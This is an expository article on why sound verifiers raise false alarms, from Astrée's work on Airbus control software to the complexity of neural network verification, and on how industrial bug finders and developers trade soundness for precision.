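# False alarms in sound verification, from industrial static analysis to large neural networks

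## Why does a sound verifier raise false alarms?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets its specification. The proof covers every input, not just those someone thought to test. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs automatically. For ordinary software, the best-developed technique is static analysis, which works out properties of all possible executions of a program without running it. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have built similar tools for neural networks. Both kinds of tool sometimes fail to prove that a safe system is safe, and then warn the user of a fault that does not exist.

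A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if it can prove every property that holds, given enough time. An alarm is any case the verifier does not prove safe, and a false alarm is an alarm on a safe case. A sound verifier therefore misses no fault of the kind it looks for, but it will raise false alarms unless it is also complete. Patrick Cousot, in his online survey *Abstract Interpretation*, classes debugging as unsound because it leaves out some executions.

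Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A tool that raised an alarm at every operation of every program would be sound but useless. Precision is harder, and even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them in a large program. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, École Normale Supérieure's project page for a sound analyser of C programs, gives the example of one false alarm per 100 operations, which in a program with 100,000 operations leaves 1,000 doubtful places for someone to examine.

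### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on whether an author treats an alarm or a certificate as the positive. Static analysts such as Cousot treat an alarm as the positive, so a false positive is a false alarm, and an unsound tool produces false negatives. Many authors on neural networks instead treat a verdict of "robust" as the positive. *Soundness and Completeness*, an online guide to network verification, therefore describes a sound method as one that produces no false positives. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) and *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) both use "false negative" for a safe input that the verifier fails to certify, which a static analyst would call a false positive. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), however, keeps the static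 analysts' usage.

### How a sound analysis loses a fact

Most sound static analysers are based on abstract interpretation, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977. It replaces the exact set of values a program can produce, which is usually impossible to compute, with a simpler set that contains it. The following three lines, shortened from an example on the Astrée page, show how this can cause a false alarm. X is an unsigned integer that may have any value from 0 upwards.

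```
B = (X == 0);
if (!B)
    Y = 1 / X;
```

The division cannot fail, because line 1 sets B to true exactly when X is zero, and line 2 lets execution continue only when B is false. Suppose an analyser describes every variable by an interval, a lowest and a highest possible value. After line 1, X lies between 0 and the largest integer, and B between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Line 2 narrows B to 0 but leaves X unchanged, because separate intervals cannot record that the two variables depend on each other. At line 3 the interval for X still contains 0, so the analyser raises a false alarm.

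The false alarm disappears if the analyser tracks two cases separately, one with B true and X equal to 0 and the other with B false and X at least 1. Only the second case continues past line 2, so the division is safe. Astrée finds this relation between B and X automatically and gives no warning. But control programs contain thousands of true-or-false variables like B, and tracking every combination separately would create more cases than any computer could handle. The designer has to choose which relations are worth the extra computation.

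Let S be the set of states the program can reach, Ŝ the analyser's over-approximation of S, and E the set of error states. Soundness requires Ŝ to contain S. If Ŝ and E have no states in common, then neither do S and E, so the program is safe. If Ŝ and E overlap, the program may still be safe, because the states they share may all be ones that the over-approximation added and the program can't reach.

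Besides the missing relations, the treatment of loops also adds to the surplus. An analyser that followed a loop round by round might never finish, so it applies a step called widening, which jumps to a larger set to make the process stop. Ignorance of the outside world is another source. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, give the example of input voltages, for which an analyser can assume any value up to the capacity of the hardware register. This assumption is always sound, but it includes readings that the real sensor may never deliver, and any alarm that depends on such readings is false.

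### Why no tool can avoid this for all software

A better abstraction can remove the false alarms on a given program, but no abstraction removes them on all programs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

No tool can always stop with the right answer about whether a program divides by zero. If we add a line that computes 1/0 to the end of a program Q that contains no division, the new program divides by zero exactly if Q finishes. We could therefore use such a tool to determine whether any division-free program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

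No tool can therefore be automatic, always terminating, sound and complete for all programs. Interactive theorem provers are not fully automatic, because they rely on a human to guide the proof. Bug-finding tools are usually unsound. Tools based on abstract interpretation have the first three properties but are incomplete. Bertrane and colleagues write that such tools "will fail on infinitely many programs" but will also succeed on infinitely many others. The theorem does not determine what happens on any particular program, so a designer who cares about a single family of programs can fit the abstractions to that family. This is how Airbus obtained an analysis of its flight control software with no false alarms.

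### The same question for a neural network

A feed-forward neural network computes a function N, layer by layer, that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most studied activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The verification problem is to determine whether N(x) satisfies a property P for every x in a set X of inputs.

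In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) asked this question about prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, where X contains every image whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most a small ε, and P requires the label to stay the same.

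A verifier can return three answers. "Proved" means that P holds throughout X. A counterexample is an input in X whose output violates P, and anyone can check it by running the network once. "Unknown" means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. VNN-LIB, the standard file format that *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes, poses the query as a search for a violation, so its users see "unsat" (no violation exists) for "proved" and "sat" for a counterexample.

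Unknowns arise in neural networks much as they do in software. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic puts each of the two neurons between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2. If P requires an output of at most 1.5, the verifier returns "unknown", although P holds. Interval arithmetic doesn't capture the fact that the two neurons are never both positive, a relation between two quantities like the one between B and X in the program.

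Researchers who verify neural networks also use the term "false alarm", but with a slightly different meaning. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues work through a small example in which the verifier fails on the whole input region and returns a spurious counterexample. They call this a false alarm. After two rounds of splitting the problem into smaller ones, the search finds a genuine counterexample. The network therefore violates its specification, so the first alarm was true by the definition given earlier, even though its counterexample was spurious.

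### A limit of cost

Splitting on the sign of x proves that the sum in the absolute-value network is at most 1. If x is at least 0, the first neuron equals x and the second equals 0; if x is at most 0, the first equals 0 and the second equals −x. The same method works for every ReLU network, provided that linear inequalities define X and P. Once each neuron is fixed as active (passes its value on) or inactive (outputs zero), everything left is linear. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) shows that the search for a violating input then becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. A network with k neurons has at most 2^k patterns of active and inactive neurons, so a verifier that tries them all will eventually finish with the right answer.

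So for a fixed ReLU network the question is decidable, and a verifier can be automatic, terminating, sound and complete at once. Rice's theorem rules out such a tool for software in general, whereas the obstacle for networks is the amount of computation. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, which gives about 2 × 10^90 possible activation patterns.

Researchers don't expect to find a method that avoids this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for the whole class. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete by encoding logical formulas as networks, so that a suitable input exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange showed that one component,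 meant to force each input to be practically 0 or 1, allowed other values. They repaired the construction and found that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is to decide whether a violating input exists. Deciding that none exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but no known method guarantees a short proof that a network is safe. Both problems take a long time to solve only if P, the class of problems that can be solved quickly, differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (28 November 2026) still described whether they differ as a major unsolved question.

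A more detailed result links verification time to the number of inputs. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space, and brute force examines the pieces one by one. With ℓ layers, n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs, this takes time of the order of n^((ℓ−1)d), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that no algorithm can do essentially better, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture stronger than the claim that P and NP differ. The exponent grows with d, which is already 784 for a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels.

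These are statements about the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the neurons, which let them prove several ACAS Xu properties by checking far fewer than 10^90 cases. In practice, though, verifiers need a time limit, and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Other verifiers are incomplete by design because they use an over-approximation that is fast to compute. Both kinds can return "unknown", but a complete verifier will eventually settle the question if given enough computing time.

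Decidability depends on whether the number of times the network runs is limited, and on its activation function. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a ReLU network only four neurons wide can imitate any computer program if its output is repeatedly fed back as input. With no limit on the repetitions, verification is undecidable, as it is for software with loops. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the case-splitting argument to any activation function made of straight pieces, but sigmoid and tanh are curved. For networks that use them, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that decidability is equivalent to a question about the exponential function, raised by Alfred Tarski and open since the 1950s. Allowing a small tolerance in the output makes the problem NP-complete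 again.

The contrast with software is also a little less sharp than it sounds. A flight computer has finite memory, and Bertrane and colleagues exempt finite models from the impossibility result. In principle one could list every state of the machine, but in practice nobody could. For a ReLU network, a single linear program can check a whole region of inputs, so they need not be listed one by one.

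Astrée and network verifiers also differ in what they report to the user. An alarm from Astrée identifies an operation, such as the division in line 3. An engineer can read that line, see why X cannot be zero there, and work out which relation the analyser lacked. An "unknown" from a network verifier identifies only the input region on which the proof failed, such as all images within ε of a certain photograph. The network has no corresponding line that an engineer could read to find the cause.

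| | Static analysis of software | Neural network verification |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the proof | Every execution of the program | Every input in the set X |
| Typical property | No division by zero, no overflow | The label stays the same |
| Safe, with proof | No alarm | "Verified", "certified", "unsat" |
| Unsafe, with a concrete input | Usually reported as an alarm like any other | "Counterexample", "adversarial example", "sat" |
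| Neither | Alarm | "Unknown", "not certified", "timeout" |
| Alarm on a safe case | False alarm, "false positive" | False alarm; "false negative" for some authors |
| What an alarm names | A line of code | An input region only |
| Why completeness fails | Undecidable for programs in general | Too expensive, for a fixed ReLU network |

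## How did Airbus bring a sound analyser down to zero false alarms?

In 2001 Airbus was planning a larger aircraft with much more software, and was concerned about the cost of testing that software. *ASTRÉE*, a set of lecture slides by Mauborgne, one of Astrée's developers, lists the company's conclusions about the tools then available. Bug finders were of little use, because critical software contains few bugs. Airbus could not hire highly trained experts to run a prover, and it could not investigate large numbers of false alarms. Patrick Cousot claimed that an analyser built for one class of programs could be faster and more precise than a general one. At the end of 2001 a team at the École Normale Supérieure started building Astrée on this principle.

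Astrée's developers chose to focus on control programs. A control program runs as one large loop. In each round, perhaps every 10 milliseconds, it reads the sensors, computes new outputs, sends them and waits for the next clock tick. Control engineers draw the computation as a block diagram, and a code generator turns the diagram into C. Astrée tries to prove that no operation in the C code can cause a run-time error, such as a division by zero, an overflow or an access outside an array.

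### From 1,200 alarms to 11

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) describes how the team removed the alarms. They worked on a program of 132,000 lines with about 10,000 global variables. It came from a family from which they had deliberately picked a program that had been in service for ten years without a run-time error, so that practically every alarm had to be false. They started with an analyser that used only intervals and a clock, which limits event counters by the maximum length of a flight. It raised 1,200 alarms.

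The team took a few alarms at a time and read the program backwards from each one until they found the fact the analyser had lost. When the existing abstract domains could express this fact, the team only had to correct the step that lost it. Otherwise, they designed a new domain. One correction often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because an unbounded value makes every later value that depends on it imprecise.

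The octagon domain, one of the additions, records inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c between pairs of variables, which intervals cannot express. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of variables, rather than exponentially as with general polyhedra, but a single octagon over 10,000 variables would still need on the order of 10¹² steps for one operation. The team therefore divided the variables into small packs, one for each block of code, and gave each pack its own octagon. A program of this size had 2,600 packs with four variables on average, so one operation on every pack takes on the order of 2,600 × 4³, or about 170,000, steps. Longer programs have more packs but not larger ones, so computing time grows almost linearly with program length. Only 400 of the 2,600 octagons improved the result, and keeping just those cut the analysis from 100 minutes to 40.

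Ellipsoids deal with digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining each new input with earlier outputs. In simplified form, a filter computes in each round

X′ = aX − bY + t and Y′ = X,

where X and Y are the last two outputs, a and b are constants, and t is an input term of size at most T. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, in *Astrée*, print a sample filter with a = 1.5 and b = 0.7. Suppose T = 1. If X and Y both lie between −M and M, interval arithmetic shows only that X′ lies within ±(2.2M + 1). The range keeps growing from round to round, so the analyser eventually warns of an overflow, although the real output stays small.

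Blanchet and colleagues looked for a region that the filter never leaves. Let q = X² − aXY + bY². If a² < 4b, the points where q is at most some constant k fill an ellipse. Putting the update into this formula with t = 0 gives q′ = b·q, so without input each round shrinks √q by the factor √b. The input can add at most T to √q. A filter that starts inside the ellipse therefore stays there as long as √(bk) + T ≤ √k, which for b between 0 and 1 means

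k ≥ (T / (1 − √b))².

For the sample values, k is about 37.5, and X always stays between −14 and 14. Astrée makes the ellipse slightly larger to allow for rounding errors, then passes the limits on X back to the interval domain.

Decision trees handle cases like the division by X in the previous section. A tree branches on the true-or-false variables and holds a separate set of intervals at the end of each branch. Its size can double with each added variable, so the team used packs here too. Their first rule allowed at most four true-or-false variables in each pack and removed dozens of alarms. A looser rule removed more, but some packs then held 36 variables and the analysis became very slow. With a limit of three, the analysis was both fast and precise.

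These domains and finer control of widening cut the count from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. The facts Astrée proved about the main loop filled 4.5 megabytes of text, including some 38,000 octagon inequalities and 1,900 ellipsoids. According to Mauborgne, the team had a complete proof for the Airbus A340's control software by autumn 2003. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380's 700,000-line program. After further additions to the tool, the analysis finished in six hours with no false alarms.

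### From 467 alarms to none

The tool's own developers achieved the reduction to 11, on a program they had studied for months. In 2007, two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, tested whether engineers at the company could do the same. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, they analysed a control program that was about 200,000 lines long after preprocessing. Each run took six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

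For each alarm, Astrée prints the operation, the chain of function calls that leads to it and the range of values that caused the warning. The engineer looks up the ranges of the variables involved and writes them on the arrows of the block diagram, working backwards until a range suddenly jumps, which is usually where the problem starts. The engineer then copies the suspect code into a small program, which Astrée can analyse much faster, and experiments there before returning to the full program.

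Tuning the options for loops and widening reduced the count to 327. A companion paper on the same program, *Astrée*, shows why this step was difficult. Delmas and Souyris traced many of the alarms to a macro, SYNC, that greatly enlarged the ranges the analyser computed. After one use of SYNC, the range of a variable grew from about −5,000 to 6,700 to between −1 million and 1.4 million. A second use extended it to the largest number the machine can hold. No existing setting helped, so Airbus sent a small example to Astrée's developers, who found that the analyser was widening too often and delivered a new version with an option to widen less. Setting that option to its lowest useful value eliminated the SYNC alarms.

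Many of the remaining 327 came from one function, G_P, which estimates values between the entries of a table. Renaming its variables, the last line computes

(z₂ · (y − T[i]) + z₁ · (T[i+1] − y)) / (T[i+1] − T[i]).

The denominator is the gap between two neighbouring entries. In the table that the engineers examined, every gap was greater than 1, so the division was safe, but Astrée still warned of a division by zero. For example, if a table has the entries 0, 10, 20 and 30 and i can be 0, 1 or 2, then T[i] lies between 0 and 20 and T[i+1] between 10 and 30. Subtracting the first interval from the second gives a range from −10 to 30, which includes zero because the intervals no longer record that the two entries are neighbours.

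The engineers added two directives to G_P, one before and one after the lines that use i, to make Astrée analyse those lines separately for each value of i. In the small example, the gap is then exactly 10 in every case. On the real program, this removed all the alarms inside G_P and many others in code that used its results, leaving only 11. The directives could not have made the analysis unsound, because they change only how Astrée does the calculation and add no assumption about the program.

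At least two of the 11 alarms were genuine. Souyris and Delmas describe this line, in which the variable is a signed 32-bit integer:

```
MODULE_NUMBER = 0x80000000 + 0x38343031;
```

The largest number such a variable can hold is 2,147,483,647. The first constant is one more than that, so the C standard gives it an unsigned type. The sum, 3,090,427,953, is also unsigned and does not fit into the variable. Most compilers handle this, but the standard leaves the result up to them. The engineers suggest writing the first constant as −2147483647 − 1, which is probably what the programmer meant.

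The other genuine alarm, in the companion paper, looks more dangerous. The program divides by the sum of two hardware inputs after checking that both are at least 25. The sum can still be zero, because the hardware can change both inputs at any moment and the program reads them again for the division. The two papers do not describe the other nine alarms individually, but they report that an industrial user who was not an expert in static analysis brought the number down to zero.

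### Why the engineers insisted on zero

A program can still be proved free of run-time errors when alarms remain, if people can show that every one of them is false. Souyris and Delmas object that this leaves the weakest step of the proof to people. Nobody can tell from an alarm alone whether it is true, so someone has to trace backwards through the program each time, which is slow and error-prone. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that false alarms on 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to clear.

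One alarm can also hide another. Suppose X is an integer between 0 and 10, and a program computes 1/X on two successive lines. Astrée warns only about the first. The C standard doesn't define what a program does after a division by zero, so Astrée continues the analysis only for executions in which X was not zero. X is then at least 1 on the second line, so the division there is safe. Delmas and Souyris give a more serious example, in which a write past the end of an array could set an unrelated variable to zero and so cause a division by zero later in the program. Astrée reports only the out-of-bounds write.

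When Astrée raises an alarm, it drops the executions in which the error occurs from the rest of the analysis. If the alarm is false, those executions never occur, so dropping them hides nothing. But if an engineer dismisses a true alarm as false, the proof does not cover what happens after the error, and no later alarm will reveal the mistake. This is a good reason to settle every alarm, and to do so by machine where possible, since among hundreds of manual judgements a few are likely to be wrong.

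Even a run with no alarms depends on the information users give the tool. Airbus gave Astrée the range of every sensor input and a maximum of 3,600,000 rounds of the main loop, which is ten hours at 10 milliseconds a round. It also supplied facts that Astrée accepts without checking, such as that a sine lies between −1 and 1. That fact is harmless, but a wrong sensor range would remove alarms as effectively as a correct one. Kästner and colleagues, some of whom work for the tool's vendor, note that Astrée lists all such assumptions in its report and that users have to check them again when the program's surroundings change. The proof also covers only run-time errors, and Souyris and Delmas point out that a program without them may still be unsafe.

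### What made zero possible

The family of programs was narrow. According to *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009), it excludes functions that call themselves, memory requested while the program runs, several tasks running at once and very complicated data structures, among other things. Coding rules for critical software already forbid some of these. A small team spent about seven years fitting the analyser to programs in the family. The analyser ended up with thirteen abstract domains, including one just for functions that compute remainders. Cousot and colleagues say that Astrée is likely to be imprecise on programs outside the family.

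Generated code helped because it is repetitive. The generator assembles a program from a small library of blocks, so a repair to one block, such as G_P, takes effect wherever the program uses that block. But generated code also made the analysis harder. Where a person would write a single test, the generator stores the result in a Boolean variable and uses it much later, which is why Astrée needed decision trees.

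The engineers could also trace an alarm to its cause, because they had each variable's range and a diagram to follow. When they saw that two table entries were always adjacent, they could direct Astrée's search for the missing fact.

Airbus's engineers could also get help from Astrée's developers. Besides the SYNC macro, Delmas and Souyris describe a second program, at the edge of the family, that passes messages between data formats. One alarm concerned an index into a table whose useful entries end at position 1,118. Astrée had combined the highest starting position with the longest run of entries, although no message has both, and so allowed indices up to 1,458. The engineers split the cases, as they had done for G_P, and the octagon domain found the right relation, but the alarm disappeared only after the developers improved how octagons and intervals exchange information. Delmas and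 Souyris conclude that "a dedicated tool requires a one-to-one customer-supplier relationship", in which the customer reveals how its programs work and the supplier keeps adapting the tool.

How often the analyser needs adapting is less clear. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make it too imprecise again. Kästner and colleagues write that the settings for a program rarely have to change as the program develops. Both may be right if most changes keep to patterns the analyser's domains already cover.

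### AstréeA and the limits of the method

Less critical aircraft software, such as cockpit displays, often runs as several threads, which are tasks that share memory and can interrupt each other. Astrée was not sound for such programs because it followed only one sequence of steps. In 2011 Airbus and the École Normale Supérieure began a four-year project to extend it. ANR's *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, the summary on the French research agency's website, gives zero false alarms as the goal and reports that an earlier phase had analysed an entire 1.6-million-line Airbus program, "albeit with many alarms".

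The extended tool, AstréeA, cannot try every order in which the threads might run. Instead, as Miné explains in *AstréeA*, it analyses each thread alone and records the values that thread may write to shared variables. It then analyses every thread again, assuming the others may write those values, and repeats this until no new values appear. This covers every possible order, but the simplest version does not track when each write happens, which led to tens of thousands of alarms. More specialised domains, including one that recognises clocks that other threads can only move forwards, reduced the number on the main test program to about a thousand.

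*Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) reports the following results. The last column is the number of lines divided by the number of alarms.

| Program | Analysis by | Lines | Alarms | Lines per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display software, 15 threads | Researchers | 2.1 million | 1,095 | 1,900 |
| Similar software for another aircraft, 11 threads | Airbus engineer | 1.9 million | 8,573 | 220 |
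| A later version of the same | Airbus engineer | 2.2 million | 10,735 | 205 |
| Part of a maintenance program, 7 threads | Airbus engineer, with the authors' help | 32,000 | 865 | 37 |
| Part of a cockpit display platform, 4 threads | Intern | 33,000 | 932 | 36 |

The two display applications do similar jobs and are about the same size, yet the second had roughly eight times as many alarms. Miné and Delmas attribute this to the greater effort that went into fitting the tool to the first, for which they designed new domains and placed 2,302 directives in the code by hand. The engineers reused most of these directives on the second application, but directives written for one program carried over only partly. Even after that work, the second application had more alarms per line than Astrée had reported on its first run on the 200,000-line control program.

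Besides threads, the maintenance program used a lot of text processing and pointer arithmetic, which flight control software hardly uses, and these caused most of the remaining alarms. The program differed in several ways from the family of programs Astrée was built for, and each difference required new abstract domains.

For software of this kind, Miné and Delmas replaced the target of zero with one alarm per 500 lines of handwritten code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code, and judged that their results almost reached it. This is fair for the first application, which had about four times the target rate in its handwritten code and twice the target rate in the rest. But the second had 16 to 20 times the target rate in its handwritten code and about 20 times in its generated code. Engineers must still review each remaining alarm by hand, which at these rates means thousands of reviews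 that they avoided under the zero target.

### How Astrée is used now

Airbus wanted a company to support the tool for the decades that its aircraft stay in service. In 2008 the École Normale Supérieure decided to sell the rights to Astrée to a German firm, AbsInt, which put it on the market in February 2009. Miné and Delmas report that by 2015 Airbus was routinely using it on its most critical control programs, the largest of which had 650,000 lines. On an undated page titled *Astrée Sound Static code Analyzer*, the reseller Indes also lists road and rail transport, medical devices, nuclear energy and space flight as markets, and offers the tool for any structured C program, including kinds that the original Astrée excluded.

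AbsInt has since added the analysis of threads to the commercial product, and *Taking Static Analysis to the Next Level* (Miné, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of it on three real projects from the car industry. The smallest, with about 178,000 lines, produced alarms at 698 places. Six of the alarms were for data races, in which two threads use the same variable at once without protection, and all six were genuine. A project of 358,000 lines had 1,796 places with ordinary alarms and almost 16,000 more with alarms about threads, nearly all of them data races. The largest, with 1.66 million lines, had 1,743 places with ordinary alarms and 5,759 with alarms about threads, although the analysis reached less than half of its code. The two larger programs protect shared data by switching interrupts off and on, which Astrée could not yet analyse precisely. Miné and colleagues were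 working on new domains for this, which they expected to reduce the number of data-race alarms considerably.

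## Why did most software companies trade soundness for fewer alarms?

Airbus reached zero alarms because its programs resembled one another and Astrée's developers spent years fitting the tool to them. A company that sells one tool to hundreds of customers cannot do this for each of them, and few of its customers need a proof. In 2002 Coverity began selling a bug finder that had started as academic research, and it gave up soundness from the outset. Bessey, Block and colleagues explain in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) that the aim was to find as many serious errors as possible with few false reports. The tool could ignore code features that caused many false reports, and in extreme cases it skipped whole functions or files. By December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed the product.

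### Coverity's cycle of distrust

In the experience of Bessey and colleagues, false reports easily cause trouble once they exceed 30% of a tool's reports. Coverity aimed for less than 20% from its stable checkers, the parts of the tool that each look for one kind of error. Both figures are rules of thumb from dealing with customers.

Someone who has seen several false reports from a tool trusts it less, and so labels the next complicated report false without investigating it. If that report was true, a real bug stays in the code and the tool's reputation gets worse anyway. This cycle of distrust can start even when the reports are correct, because people tend to label as false whatever they don't understand. One programmer, shown a write past the end of an array, wrongly insisted that the C standard allows writing one element too far.

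Coverity's developers had expected better technology to eliminate false reports, but this behaviour convinced them that it could not. They dropped checkers whose reports were correct but hard to explain. For many years these included the checkers for concurrency errors, in which threads interfere with each other. The analysis that produced reports had to be simple enough for users to repeat in their heads, although the developers could make the analysis that suppressed false reports as elaborate as they liked, because users never saw it.

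Finding more bugs could also upset customers. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when a new version of the tool raised the total to 3,600. The manager was furious that the new version had undone the team's progress and that the old one had missed those errors. Coverity afterwards tried to keep the change in results below 5% per release. Developers of a sound analyser have much less freedom to limit such changes, because the analyser has to report everything it cannot prove safe.

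### What Google and Facebook measured

Google's engineers count "effective false positives", which *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines as reported issues on which the developer takes no positive action. These differ from false alarms because a real fault counts if the developer doesn't understand it and so leaves it alone, and a mistaken warning doesn't count if it prompts the developer to make the code clearer.

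Google's limit on effective false positives depends on where the warning appears. It allows none in compiler errors, because these stop a developer's work. It allows up to 10% during code review, when colleagues read a proposed change before it enters the codebase. Sadowski and colleagues say the first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers.

Tricorder, the platform that shows the warnings, puts a "Please fix" and a "Not useful" button beside each one, and its team disables any analyser whose ratio of complaints goes above 10%. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times a day, so slightly under 5% of the clicks were complaints. Google's book on software engineering also puts the overall effective false-alarm rate just below 5%. If that figure comes from the clicks, it leaves out every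 warning that people ignored without clicking either button.

Some of the complaints were wrong. One check warned about too many arguments in calls to a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder %s. About once a week, a developer complained that the warning was false because the number of placeholders matched the number of arguments. Each time, the developer had used a different placeholder, so the warning was right. These complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to explain that the function accepts only %s.

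Google had earlier tried the FindBugs tool, first through a dashboard that few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of its warnings, many of which were correct but not worth the time to fix. They filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed only 640.

Facebook got programmers to fix far more issues by changing when it reported them, without making the analysis more precise. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes the first use of Infer, an analyser that follows values across many functions. Infer ran every night on the company's whole Android codebase, and its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost nobody acted, although the developers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. They then ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted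 the results during code review. The share of issues that programmers fixed rose to over 70%.

The programmers said that a report from the nightly run made them drop their current work and recall other code, which might not be theirs. During review, they already had the right code in mind. A low rate of false reports was therefore not enough to get bugs fixed. The figures come from one company's rollout without a control group, but a small change in the mix of bugs could not explain such a large jump.

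Facebook accepted more false reports where a missed bug would do more damage. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, tracks untrusted input through 100 million lines of code. Security engineers see all its alarms, while ordinary programmers see only the more reliable categories. Engineers acted on about 80% of the reports. Distefano and colleagues knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have found but missed, though they point out that nobody can count the unknown ones. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, likewise noticed that some developer communities had begun to tolerate high rates of false reports, contrary to earlier conventional wisdom.

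### Which reports Linux developers examined

The Linux kernel is an example of how developers respond to static analysis reports when no employer makes them read them. *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* (Guo and Engler, 2009) followed 2,125 reports that Coverity's tool produced between February 2006 and December 2007. Developers triaged 61% of them, meaning they tried to decide whether the report was true and recorded a verdict, even if only "unsure". They left the other 39%, roughly 830 reports, without a verdict.

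Whether developers triaged a report depended most on the kind of error. They triaged 86% of the reports about reading uninitialised values, but only 51% of those about null pointers and 38% of those about unsafe use of negative return values. The three checkers with the highest rates of false reports also had the lowest triage rates among those with more than a few reports. Across all twelve checkers, the rank correlation between false-report rate and triage rate was −0.49, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation.

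Difficulty may explain part of this, since reports from the checkers with many false reports also tended to require reading several functions. But the change over time suggests distrust played a role too. For the two checkers with the most false reports, developers triaged 72% of the reports from the first scan and only 37% and 41% from later ones. The overall triage rate fell only from 63% to 59%.

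Developers were also more likely to look at a report if the file was less than two years old (71% against 54% for older files). Of the reports that waited more than a year for triage, 54% ended as "unsure", compared with 17% of the rest. These are correlations, and developers probably triaged simple reports first, but alarms that nobody reads promptly may never get a definite verdict.

### Soundiness and the reply to it

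By 2015 unsoundness was normal even among academic tools, though many papers mentioned it only in passing. Livshits and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that every realistic whole-program analyser they knew of made unsound choices on purpose. They proposed the word "soundy" for an analyser that covers every possible behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignores some behaviour of a few features that experts know to be difficult.

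Their examples include `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs a piece of text as code. If the analyser cannot determine what the text will be, a sound analysis must assume it could do anything, including change any variable within its reach. After one such call, the analyser can establish very little about the program, so it raises alarms almost everywhere. A soundy analyser instead assumes that the call does nothing, which preserves precision but misses any faults the call causes.

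Livshits and colleagues asked researchers to state such gaps openly and measure their effect. Users learn little from a claim that an analysis is sound except for `eval` if nearly every large program calls `eval`. They limited their defence to uses where missed faults are tolerable, such as code editors and general bug finders, and distinguished these from program verifiers.

Astrée's designers kept it sound by limiting it to programs without the most difficult features, which a company with millions of lines of ordinary JavaScript cannot do. Smaragdakis (2016), who helped write the manifesto, said in a talk that an analysis that is sound for a restricted model of a language is typically unsound for the full language.

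People who have to certify software cannot accept the soundy compromise. In *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, Chapman quotes DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the aviation software standard, which defines an analysis method as formal only if it is sound. When a soundy tool raises no alarm, a fault may still lie in the behaviour it ignored, so the absence of alarms is not formal evidence of safety. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Livshits and colleagues did not propose soundiness for people who need proofs.

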